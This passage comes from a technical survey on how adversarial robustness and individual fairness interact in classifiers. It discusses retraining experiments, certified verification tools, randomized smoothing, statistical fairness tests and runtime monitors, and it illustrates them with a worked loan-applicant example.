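Suppose an attack lowers Ana's income slightly and the classifier then refuses her. The developer adds the altered file to the training data with the label "approve". In the simplest version, the developer attacks a finished classifier once and retrains it on the enlarged dataset. A stronger version attacks every batch of records during training, so the attack always targets the classifier's current weaknesses. It minimises the average over all training records (v, y) of

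max ℓ(y, f(v + δ)) over every δ in Δ,

which is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. The exact maximum is too expensive to compute, so a few steps of PGD usually stand in for it.

Ana's male copy does not appear in this formula, but training may still make him more likely to get the same decision as Ana. If it raises Ana's approval probability from 0.55 to 0.90, changing her gender is less likely to move her across the cutoff. Training could also make the same decision less likely, because a classifier that has to give the same answer across a range of incomes may rely more on features that the attack never alters, possibly including gender.

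### RobustFair's retraining experiment

In the 2023 RobustFair paper, Li and colleagues retrained six-layer networks on Adult, German Credit, bank marketing and COMPAS, once for each of seven attacks. They attacked training records, kept the altered records that closely resembled the original data, and added them to the training set. Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG) is a robustness attack related to Auto-PGD, but its search directions vary more. The table gives averages over the four datasets. Its last column is the share of people who get the same wrong answer as all their counterparts, calculated as IF minus the share that is both correct and fair.

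| Source of the added examples | Accuracy | IF | Correct and fair | Wrong but fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original networks) | 88.4% | 79.3% | 73.0% | 6.3% |
| FGSM | 87.6% | 77.1% | 70.8% | 6.3% |
| PGD | 87.4% | 81.0% | 73.6% | 7.4% |
| Auto-PGD | 86.9% | 81.9% | 74.4% | 7.5% |
| ACG | 86.9% | 77.3% | 71.1% | 6.2% |
| ADF | 87.1% | 81.8% | 74.1% | 7.7% |
| EIDIG | 87.3% | 74.7% | 68.2% | 6.5% |
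| RobustFair | 87.3% | 89.0% | 80.2% | 8.8% |

Whether an attack targets robustness or fairness doesn't predict its effect on IF. Two of the four robustness attacks raised the IF score and two lowered it. Of the two fairness attacks, ADF and EIDIG, one raised it and the other lowered it. Some of these changes could be due to chance. Li and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied across runs, and German Credit has only 1,000 records. If its test set held 200 people, different outcomes for 16 of them would move the four-dataset average by two points.

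RobustFair raises IF by 9.7 points, compared with 2.5 for ADF. People whom the network now classifies correctly along with all their counterparts account for 7.2 of RobustFair's points, and people who now get the same wrong answer as their counterparts account for the other 2.5. Such shared wrong answers make up more than half of ADF's gain (1.4 of 2.5 points), so the IF score alone makes ADF's repair look better than it is. Li and colleagues say RobustFair's gain came with no loss in accuracy, but accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

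RobustFair's examples may have worked best because they cover both kinds of failure, but its networks also probably trained on many more examples. In a separate comparison that started from about 100 test records per dataset, RobustFair generated 9,110 altered records on average, EIDIG 1,362 and FGSM 93. The number of examples can't be the whole explanation, though, because ACG generated 4,799 and lowered IF, while PGD generated 217 and raised it.

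The methods also labeled their examples differently. The robustness attacks reused the original labels, ADF and EIDIG used a vote of several models, and RobustFair estimated labels from the network's own loss. When the network's output changes suddenly, the estimated label tends to change with it, so some of RobustFair's examples may have trained the new network to repeat the old one's mistakes.

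The rule for selecting examples is another weak point. Li and colleagues tried six similarity thresholds and report results for 0.85, where most of the retrained networks did best. If they compared the thresholds on the test data, the reported gains are too high. They attribute the peak to higher thresholds admitting more examples, but their rule keeps examples whose similarity exceeds the threshold, so a higher threshold admits fewer. They also did not measure AR after retraining, so the experiment can't show whether fairness examples make a network more robust.

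### The 2026 defence

In *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness* (KDD 2026), Li, Xue and colleagues ran RIFair on 1,000 training biographies from Bias in Bios, added the failures it found to the training data, and retrained all four encoders. To measure the effect, they attacked the retrained encoders with RIFair on test biographies.

| Failure | Before retraining | After retraining |
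|---|---|---|
| Robust biased | 25.9% | 13.5% |
| Unrobust fair | 42.9% | 30.6% |
| Unrobust biased | 31.5% | 15.5% |

Retraining reduced every encoder's rate of each kind of failure by between 10.7 and 19.6 percentage points. The three kinds of failure can overlap, so their rates can add up to more than 100%, as BERT's did before retraining (103.1%).

After retraining, the two biased outcomes fell by about half, while the unrobust fair outcome, in which both predictions are wrong, fell by less than a third. Some of the remaining unrobust fair cases may be biographies that the encoders got wrong before any change, and training against rewording may do little to correct those errors. Both predictions were still wrong under attack on 30.6% of biographies, so the encoders' average resistance rate for robust individual fairness (RIF) can't exceed 0.694.

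The main weakness of the test is that the same attack, RIFair, generated both the training examples and the test examples. RIFair takes its substitutes from a fixed list of synonyms, so an encoder could learn that "Lady" and "Female" are interchangeable in a biography without becoming less sensitive to wording in general. An attack using words outside the list would then succeed as often as before. An evaluator could check this by training on half of the synonyms and attacking with the other half.

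Earlier defences have failed in a similar way. Anish Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that many defences only obscured the gradients that attacks relied on, without making the networks robust (cited in Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026, *GF-Score*).

Li and colleagues also don't report accuracy on unaltered biographies after retraining. The drop in unrobust fair failures is evidence against a large loss of accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

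### An independent test in both directions

Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, trained text classifiers for robustness and measured fairness, then did the reverse, on two of the KDD datasets, Jigsaw and Bias in Bios. Their main robustness method was interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates an upper limit on the loss over all allowed synonym substitutions and trains the network to lower it, so training doesn't depend on which failures an attack finds. They measured robustness as certified accuracy, the share of texts for which it is proven that no allowed substitution causes an error.

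Their fairness measure compares groups rather than comparing individuals with their counterparts. It sums the differences between each group's true positive rate and the overall rate. For Jigsaw, it does the same for false positive rates and adds the two sums. The table shows the results for a small convolutional network.

| Training | Jigsaw: certified accuracy | Jigsaw: group gap | Bias in Bios: certified accuracy | Bias in Bios: group gap |
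|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.270 | 0.508 | 0.115 | 0.131 |
| IBP | 0.934 | 0.184 | 0.702 | 0.127 |
| IBP with gender swaps | 0.912 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.104 |
| Fairness: reweighted examples | 0.214 | 0.505 | 0.095 | 0.118 |
| Fairness: debiased word representations | 0.404 | 0.525 | 0.070 | 0.106 |
| Fairness: adversarial debiasing | 0.644 | 0.491 | 0.180 | 0.114 |

Robustness training with interval bound propagation (IBP) cut the fairness gap on Jigsaw by almost two thirds but hardly changed it on Bias in Bios. Pruksachatkun and colleagues write that IBP improved fairness more than the dedicated fairness methods did on both datasets, but on Bias in Bios all three of those methods reached a smaller gap than IBP did. IBP also lowered ordinary accuracy, from 0.787 to 0.743 on Bias in Bios. Fairness training lowered certified accuracy in three of six cases and raised it in the other three.

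Adding gender swaps to IBP training comes closest to training for RIF, because the classifier must also stay correct when "he" is replaced with "she". On Bias in Bios, this reduced the gap to 0.104 without reducing robustness. On Jigsaw, the gap was larger than with IBP alone. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest that the list of swaps was too narrow, since it covered male and female words while the Jigsaw groups also include non-binary people and several sexual orientations.

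Combining methods can also widen the gap. IBP with debiased word representations had the smallest gap of all on Bias in Bios (0.101), but on Jigsaw the combination had a gap of 0.459, compared with 0.184 for IBP alone.

### Why the two kinds of training partly overlap

Chai and Wang (2023), in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, offer a reason for these mixed results, again for group fairness. They compare a robustness attack with a fairness attack, which widens the gap between two groups' average approval probabilities by raising the scores of the advantaged group and lowering those of the disadvantaged group. The robustness attack lowers the scores of people who deserve approval and raises those of people who deserve refusal.

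| | Deserves approval | Deserves refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Disadvantaged group** | both attacks lower the score | fairness attack lowers it, robustness attack raises it |
| **Advantaged group** | fairness attack raises it, robustness attack lowers it | both attacks raise the score |

When the robustness and fairness attacks push a person's features in the same direction, training against one also trains against the other. For everyone else, Chai and Wang prove that robustness carries over from similar people in the other group. For example, if the classifier correctly approves both an advantaged and a disadvantaged applicant, the robustness attack can change the advantaged applicant's probability by at most as much as the fairness attack changes the disadvantaged applicant's, plus √n·α·K·d for each step. Here n is the number of features, α the step size, K a limit on how fast the classifier's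 gradient can change, and d the distance between the two applicants at that step.

The extra term can be large. With 100 features, steps of 0.01, K = 1 and a distance of 0.5, it comes to 0.05 per step, or 0.5 after ten steps. A guarantee that a probability won't change by much more than 0.5 is of little use, so the theorem is informative only for people who are very alike.

In one set of experiments on four datasets, networks trained against the robustness attack also withstood the fairness attack better than ordinary networks. On Adult, networks trained against the fairness attack reportedly withstood the robustness attack better too. Making a network fair without adversarial training gave it little protection. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, a small change to the images raised the gap in true positive rates between young and old people from 0.03 to 0.86.

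### One penalty for both properties

Training can also include both requirements from the start. Ehyaei and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss on each person v:

μ₁·(highest loss on any counterpart) + μ₂·γ + μ₃·(size of the gradient).

The counterparts come from a causal model and keep the person's own label y, so the first term penalizes a wrong prediction for the worst-treated counterpart. The gradient is taken only over the numeric features, and when it is small, a slight change in a feature such as income barely raises the loss. A small gradient guarantees little if the loss curves sharply, so γ measures how far the loss departs from a straight line near v. The developer chooses the three weights μ.

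Each method was run with 100 random seeds. The table shows two failure rates, so lower is better. "Unfair" is the share of people with a counterpart who gets a different decision. "Fragile" is the share whose decision changes under a small change to their non-sensitive features.

| Training | Adult: unfair | Adult: fragile | COMPAS: unfair | COMPAS: fragile | Linear synthetic data: unfair | Linear synthetic data: fragile |
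|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Adversarial | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Joint penalty | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Plain adversarial training did not change unfairness on the Adult dataset, while the joint penalty removed most of it. On the linear synthetic data, adversarial training doubled the unfair share. It also made the classifier more fragile instead of less, so the training probably went wrong there. The same pattern appeared on a second synthetic dataset, where the unfair share rose from 0.02 to 0.28.

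Neither failure rate uses the correct label, so the results depend on the classifier staying accurate. Ehyaei and colleagues report that accuracy was slightly lower with the joint penalty than with ordinary training. They also note that training with a penalty doesn't guarantee a fair classifier.

A joint objective can also disturb a property it leaves out. Rivas and Frank trained income classifiers on Adult against PGD, with and without a limit on the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. Without the limit, adversarial training of the logistic regression removed 86% of the extra gender gap that an attack causes, but it only narrowed the gap in high-income predictions on unaltered records from 18.95 to 18.48 points.

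With the limit, the gap under attack fell from 19.2 to 9.2 points, and balanced accuracy fell by 4.6 points. Among people with high incomes, the first classifier had correctly identified men as high earners more often than women, by 16.1 points, while the limited one identified women more often, by 2.7 points. For the small neural network, the same gap went from 9.9 points in favour of men to 9.8 in favour of women. A test that only flips the recorded sex would have missed all of this, because neither classifier received sex as an input.

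### Classes and groups that stay fragile

Adversarial training can raise the average AR score and still leave some classes much less robust than others. According to Shah and colleagues, Philipp Benz and colleagues were the first to document this, with differences of more than 30 percentage points in robust accuracy between classes. Han Xu and colleagues (2021) called it the robust fairness problem and proposed giving the weaker classes more weight during training. Vedant Nanda and colleagues studied the corresponding gap between social groups. According to Rivas and Frank, Sooksatra and colleagues found that adversarial training on the Adult dataset can also increase a measure of unfairness based on the two sexes' error rates.

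A classifier that is more robust on one class than another can also be more robust for one group than another, even if it doesn't use group membership. Suppose a bank's classifier withstands attacks on 60% of the applicants who deserve approval and 90% of those who deserve refusal. If 60% of men and 30% of women deserve approval, AR is 0.72 for men and 0.81 for women. An IF test would not detect this gap, because each applicant and their counterpart can still get the same decision.

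Shah and colleagues measured gaps in robustness between classes in 22 adversarially trained image classifiers, 17 of them for CIFAR-10. They score each image by subtracting the runner-up's probability from that of the correct class and multiplying by √(π/2), about 1.25. Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20 give 0.63, and a misclassified image scores zero. Under the method's assumptions, no change to the image smaller than its score can alter the decision, so they can compute the score without running an attack. They average the scores within each class.

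Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs were the weakest in the other four. Cars were the strongest in ten. Shah and colleagues attribute the pattern to the images themselves, since the models came from different training methods and cats and dogs look alike. All the models had undergone adversarial training, so we can't tell from this study how much of the gap between classes that training caused.

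They conclude that more robust models treat classes less equally, because the gap between the strongest and weakest class grows with the average score. But their figures also support the opposite conclusion. The five models with the highest average scores have the five best scores for their weakest class and the five lowest Gini coefficients, a measure of inequality relative to the average. The model with the smallest gap scores only 0.158 on its strongest class, while the most robust model scores 0.335 on cats, so few people would prefer the first model for its smaller gap.

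The scores also depend on how confident a model is, so some of the differences in score between models are not due to robustness. Two of the CIFAR-10 models classify 73.7% and 72.9% of images correctly under AutoAttack, but their average scores are 0.105 and 0.488.

Measurements with AutoAttack avoid this problem and show that narrowing the gap between classes can lower average robustness. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, a 2025 paper, reports a CIFAR-10 network with 50.25% robust accuracy on average and 31.00% on its worst class. Giving weak classes extra weight and larger training changes raised the worst class to 35.00% but lowered the average to 49.17%. On the standard test set, which has 1,000 images in each of ten classes, that is 40 more correct decisions in the worst class and 108 fewer overall.

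## Can a pass be proved, or checked after deployment?

An attack gives only an upper limit on the resistance rate, the share of inputs that are safe. A verifier is a program that proves, for some inputs, that no allowed change can cause a failure, so the share of inputs it proves safe is a lower limit. Suppose a verifier proves 550 of 1,000 loan applications safe, an attack breaks 300, and neither settles the other 150. The true resistance rate then lies between 0.55 and 0.70.

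### Ranges in place of numbers

A verifier can't run the network on every possible income. Instead, it calculates limits on the output over a whole range of inputs. Take a tiny network that reads Ana's income x (0.41 after rescaling) and her time in the job t (0.30):

h₁ = max(0, x + t)

h₂ = max(0, x − t)

output = h₁ − h₂ − 0.42

The bank approves Ana if the output is positive, and hers is 0.71 − 0.11 − 0.42 = 0.18. If each feature may change by up to 0.05, x runs from 0.36 to 0.46 and t from 0.25 to 0.35. Then h₁ lies between 0.61 and 0.81, and h₂ between 0.01 and 0.21. The lowest h₁ and the highest h₂ give an output of 0.61 − 0.21 − 0.42 = −0.02, so this doesn't prove that Ana keeps her loan. It doesn't show that she could lose it either, because the lowest h₁ requires a low income and the highest h₂ requires a high one, and she can't have both.

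Splitting the range solves the problem. For incomes from 0.36 to 0.41, h₂ is at most 0.16, so the output is at least 0.61 − 0.16 − 0.42 = 0.03. For incomes from 0.41 to 0.46, the output is also at least 0.03. Both lower bounds are positive, which proves that Ana is approved under every allowed change.

The verifier could also carry formulas through the network instead of numbers, a method known as symbolic interval analysis. Both neurons stay positive over the whole range, so the output simplifies to 2t − 0.42, which is at least 0.08. In a larger network, many neurons are positive for part of the range and zero for the rest, and no single formula covers both cases. With n such neurons, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases.

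A low proven share can therefore mean that the classifier is fragile or that the limits are loose. Training with interval bound propagation tightens a network's limits, which is probably part of why it raised certified accuracy so much in the experiments by Pruksachatkun and colleagues.

### Proofs of individual fairness

A robustness verifier proves that a classifier gives every input in a set the same label. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) points out that this is the wrong property for individual fairness (IF) over a population, because it would require the same decision for everyone. IF allows different people to get different decisions, as long as each person gets the same decision as their counterparts.

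*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) encodes two copies of the network, one for a person and one for a counterpart. It passes both copies to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. Here the conditions describe a person and counterpart who receive different labels.

The solver settled only one of 25 small networks in 30 hours when given the plain encoding. Biswas and Rajan then divided the population into parts, such as people in their eighties who work 51 to 60 hours a week, and deleted the neurons that stay at zero throughout each part. With these changes, the solver settled 19 networks within 30 minutes each and three more within an hour. The largest network had 318 neurons.

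All 22 of these networks were unfair, and the solver settled each one by finding a single discriminatory pair, which an attack can also do. The proofs of fairness cover only parts of the population. One German Credit network was fair in 199 of 201 parts, but for most of the Adult networks, Fairify had got through less than 1% of the 16,000 parts when time ran out. If the solver fails on a part, Fairify may also delete neurons that are almost always zero. The proof then applies to the reduced network, which Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying in place of the original.

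Fairify also tested a stricter property, which lets a person and their counterpart differ slightly in an ordinary attribute as well. This resembles IF with separate perturbations. Over a whole population, it has the same problem as Dwork's condition with hard labels, because similar people fall on both sides of any cutoff. The additional violations Fairify found under this definition are therefore unsurprising.

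FairQuant, by Kim and colleagues, uses symbolic intervals instead of a solver. It calculates one output range for all the men in a part of the population and another for all the women. If both ranges lie on the same side of the cutoff, every pair in that part is treated equally. If not, it splits the part and tries again. The paper illustrates this with a hiring network and 30 pairs of applicants, with interview scores from 1 to 5 and up to five years of experience. The first calculation is inconclusive. Splitting off the scores of 4 and 5 proves 12 pairs fair (40%), and splitting off the score of 3 proves another six fair.

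They ran both tools on 32 networks with a limit of 30 minutes each. The table gives four of them.

| Dataset | Input features | Hidden neurons | FairQuant: time | FairQuant: proved fair | FairQuant: undecided | Fairify: proved fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 20 | 9 | 7 seconds | 58.4% | 41.6% | 3.0% |
| Adult | 13 | 128 | 4 minutes | 19.1% | 80.9% | 0% |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 300 | 71 seconds | 87.0% | 13.0% | 3.7% |
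| COMPAS | 6 | 10,000 | 101 seconds | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |

FairQuant found at least one discriminatory pair in each of the 32 networks. Its proven shares cover every possible combination of features, more than 435 trillion for the German Credit network, and count unlikely combinations as much as likely ones. These shares are therefore not comparable with a resistance rate, which describes the files in a test set.

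FairQuant's COMPAS result, with 10,000 neurons and nothing undecided, is probably a smaller advance in scale than it looks. For all seven COMPAS networks, the share that FairQuant proved unfair equals the number of discriminatory pairs divided by 625. This suggests that the population contained only 625 pairs, which a program could have checked by running the network 1,250 times. The results for Adult, with 13 features and at most 200 neurons, are a better guide to what the method can do.

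*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane et al., 2022) covers the version of IF in which inputs within a distance ε must have outputs within δ. The method encloses the curved parts of the network between straight lines, which turns the question into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. It is "anytime", so the user can stop it early and still have a valid, though looser, limit on how far the outputs can differ. It can also be used during training.

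More recent work tries to produce fair networks instead of only checking finished ones. *Correct-By-Construction* notes that verification doesn't improve an unfair model, and proposes starting from a network that Fairify can prove fair and then training it in a way that keeps it provably fair. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* aims to correct networks that are already trained. Network size remains the obstacle. Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2025 that verification usually fails on networks with more than 1,000 neurons, and the text encoders in the KDD experiments have tens of millions of weights or more.

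### What would a proof of robust individual fairness take?

With hard labels, a classifier passes robust individual fairness (RIF) for Ana if it passes adversarial robustness (AR) for each of her counterparts, judged against her correct label. A robustness verifier can therefore prove RIF without new theory. RIF does require a single label for Ana and all her counterparts, although proving one label for a whole set of inputs was the wrong goal for IF.

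Suppose the tiny network also reads gender, and h₁ becomes max(0, x + t − 0.05g), where g is 1 for men and 0 for women. Ana's proof is unchanged. Her male copy's output is 2t − 0.47, which is at least 0.03, so he is always approved too. With plain ranges, the lower limit on his output is −0.07 over the whole range of incomes and −0.02 with two pieces, and it becomes positive (0.005) only with four. Proving RIF for Ana therefore takes six pieces, two for her and four for her male copy, while proving her AR alone takes two.

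On the Adult data, proving each counterpart separately would take 710 proofs per person. The verifier can reduce this work by treating a sensitive attribute as a range as well. In the example, a symbolic calculation with g anywhere from 0 to 1 gives 2t − 0.05g − 0.42 ≥ 0.03, which covers both Ana and her copy. Including meaningless values such as g = 0.5 can only loosen the limit, so the proof is still valid. The same method could cover all 71 ages in one calculation, splitting the range only where the limits are too loose. The amount of computation would then depend on how strongly the network responds to age.

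Fairify's stricter property is close to RIF, but it checks only whether two decisions agree, not whether they are correct. The training with gender swaps by Pruksachatkun and colleagues comes closer because it bounds the loss over synonyms and swapped gender words together. The same bound on a test text would prove RIF for that text, at least for gender and the listed synonyms.

### Smoothing a classifier until it is fair

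Randomized smoothing needs no access to the inside of the network. It changes the classifier so that a guarantee holds by construction, and Yeom and Fredrikson worked out how much noise a given fairness requirement calls for. Their distance between two people u and v is

d(u, v) = √(Σ wᵢ·(uᵢ − vᵢ)²),

where the weight wᵢ determines how much feature i counts. The developer adds random noise from a normal distribution to each feature, with variance 1/(2π·wᵢ). Yeom and Fredrikson prove that for any original classifier with two labels, the approval rates among two people's noisy copies then differ by at most the distance between them.

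Suppose a bank approves everyone who earns at least 40,000, and a regulator wants approval chances to differ by at most 0.02 for every 1,000 of difference in income. With income in thousands, √w is 0.02, so the noise has a standard deviation of 1/(0.02·√(2π)), or about 20. Without noise, the rule would approve Ana, who earns 41,000, and refuse someone who earns 39,000. If the bank instead adds noise to each income many times and applies its rule to each result, it approves 52% of Ana's noisy copies and 48% of the other person's. The difference of 0.04 just meets the limit for incomes 2,000 apart.

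The drawback is less precision for everyone else. An applicant with 80,000 now has a 98% chance of approval instead of 100%, and one with 20,000 has a 16% chance.

The same noise gives a robustness guarantee. If an applicant's smoothed chance is 0.70 and can fall by at most 0.02 per 1,000 of income, then no income change of less than 10,000 can bring it below 0.50. The formula that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 gives a slightly larger figure, about 10,500. For Ana, whose smoothed chance is 0.52, the guarantee covers only income changes of less than 1,000.

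If the bank converts the smoothed chances into hard labels by approving everyone above 0.50, the robustness guarantee still holds because it concerns the label, but the fairness guarantee fails because the old cutoff at 40,000 returns. Yeom and Fredrikson note this conflict and therefore also report the average probability that their smoothed models give to the correct class.

Smoothing can't easily enforce equal treatment of counterparts either. That would require a weight of zero on gender. The formula then gives infinite noise on gender, which amounts to hiding it from the classifier.

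Exact smoothing would need infinitely many noisy copies, so in practice the developer samples n of them, and the guarantee becomes approximate. With two labels, the difference between two people's outputs exceeds the limit by more than ε with a probability of at most

4·e^(−n·ε²).

For n = 100,000 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.00018. For n = 10,000 it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. A single loan decision would thus take 100,000 runs of the classifier.

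Yeom and Fredrikson set the weights in proportion to those of the smallest distance under which a linear model trained on the same data is fair. Suppose the linear model recommends a loan of 0.3 times income, plus 200 for each year in the job, plus 500 for men. Ana, who earns 41,000 and has six years in the job, is then 300 + 400 + 500 = 1,200 away from a man who earns 42,000 and has four years, although the model's recommendations for them differ by only 400. The distance is larger because it adds all three differences, whereas in the recommendation his shorter time in the job offsets part of his advantage.

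They tested the approach on four datasets and found that networks smoothed with normally distributed noise roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of the linear model. On three datasets this is weak evidence for the approach, since the unsmoothed network was already within 1.5 percentage points of the linear model. The fourth is more convincing, because the network reached 96.6% against the linear model's 82.2%, and smoothing lowered its accuracy by at most 0.2 points under two of the three distances. But the task there was to detect epileptic seizures from brain recordings, where fairness between people is not the issue.

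### A confidence interval for unfairness

A bank that can neither verify nor smooth its classifier can still measure how uncertain its test result is. In *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021) change the features of each person in a test set in small steps that raise the classifier's loss. A penalty keeps the altered person close to the original under a fair distance, which ignores differences related to gender and race. They then divide the loss on the altered person by the loss on the original. A ratio of 1 means the search found no worse treatment of a similar person.

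With the average ratio S, its standard deviation V and n people, they calculate

T = S − 1.645·V/√n,

and call the classifier unfair if T exceeds 1.25. The threshold adapts the four-fifths rule from US employment law, under which the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose S is 1.40 and V is 1.2. With 400 people, T is 1.30 and the classifier fails. With 100 people, T is only 1.20, and the evidence is not strong enough to reject it. If a classifier's true average ratio is at most 1.25, a large enough sample will lead to a wrong rejection at most about 5% of the time.

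Maity and colleagues ran the test on the Adult data, using ten splits into training and test records. None of the classifiers used race or gender as an input.

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy | T | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.817 | 3.68 | 10 of 10 |
| Features related to race and gender removed by projection | 0.825 | 1.66 | 9 of 10 |
| Trained for group fairness | 0.800 | 5.71 | 10 of 10 |
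| Trained for individual fairness | 0.765 | 1.02 | 0 of 10 |

The ordinary network would pass a test that only flips the recorded gender, but it clearly fails this one because the two tests use different distances between people. Maity and colleagues trained two models to predict gender and race from the other features, and treated people as similar if they differed only in the directions those models relied on. The test therefore covers proxies for gender and race, but its result depends on the quality of these two models. In a simulation, tilting the distance by 5 or 10 degrees made the test reject some fair classifiers.

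When loss ratios are averaged, a small change in a confident prediction can count heavily. If the probability of Ana's correct label falls from 0.999 to 0.99, her loss grows tenfold, although her decision is not in doubt. Maity and colleagues also offer a version that divides the error rate on altered people by the error rate on the originals. Its value for the ordinary network was 2.26, and it led to nearly the same rejections. Like RIF, this version judges every altered person against the original's correct label. But because it is a ratio, a classifier that refuses everyone gets exactly 1 and passes, as it does under IF.

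The interval accounts for chance in which people were chosen for the test, but not for a weak search. On the Adult data, the test rejected the unfair classifiers only if the search ran for enough steps. The test also needs the model's gradients, so it suits the bank's own staff better than outsiders.

### Watching the decisions as they happen

The checks so far all happen before the bank uses the classifier, on files that somebody chose. Gupta and colleagues propose checking the real decisions, against the same ε-δ condition that Benussi and colleagues use. The distance between inputs compares the pixels of images for AR and the features of people for IF. A program called a monitor stores every past input and decision. When a new input arrives, the monitor looks for similar past inputs that received a different decision, and raises an alarm if it finds any. Suppose the bank approves Ana in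 March and in June refuses a man with the same file except for an income of 40,900. The alarm shows Ana's decision as the conflicting one, and a loan officer can look at both files.

A single alarm proves that the classifier violates the condition, but a lack of alarms doesn't prove anything about people who haven't applied yet. If no man with a file like Ana's ever applies, the monitor can't test how the classifier would treat such a man. Gupta and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the monitor counts only failures that happen in practice and makes no assumptions about future applicants that could turn out to be wrong.

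Comparing each new input with every stored one takes longer as the history grows. Gupta and colleagues tested several ways of sorting the stored inputs so that the search can skip most of them. One divides each feature into bands of width ε and first checks only the new input's band and the neighbouring ones. They ran their monitors on a sequence of 10.5 million records, on networks with over 350 million weights, and on images with 150,500 input values. The monitor reads only inputs and decisions, so the size of the network doesn't slow it. But on the largest images, the search needed a machine with 256 GB of memory.

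They compared the weakest and the most robust published networks for three image collections, on sequences that included deliberately attacked images:

| Images | Alarm rate, weakest network | Alarm rate, most robust network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.948 | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.344 | 0.316 |
| ImageNet | 0.767 | 0.186 |

Gupta and colleagues label the rates as percentages, but they are probably fractions, since an alarm rate below 1% would be surprisingly low for an undefended network under attack. Robust training clearly reduced the alarms on two of the three collections, but even the best networks raised them on at least about a fifth of the inputs. The CIFAR-10 network came from Bartoldson and colleagues. The sequences contained attacks, so the rates don't predict how often alarms would occur in ordinary use.

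Fewer alarms can also mean fewer similar inputs. When Gupta and colleagues corrupted images more heavily, the alarm rate usually fell. They suspect that the corrupted images had become too different from the originals to count as similar. Baseline networks from two earlier papers set off alarms on 1.8% and 55.4% of the inputs in COMPAS, a dataset of records about people, so the choice of network can greatly affect the alarm rate there.

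The monitor's condition leaves out the correct answer, so a classifier that refuses everyone never sets off an alarm. But under label invariance, two counterparts have the same correct answer, so an alarm about them means the classifier is wrong about at least one and fails RIF for both, even if the correct answer is unknown. To find the cases where both people are wrongly refused, the bank would need to know whether they would have repaid, and it only learns that about applicants it approves.
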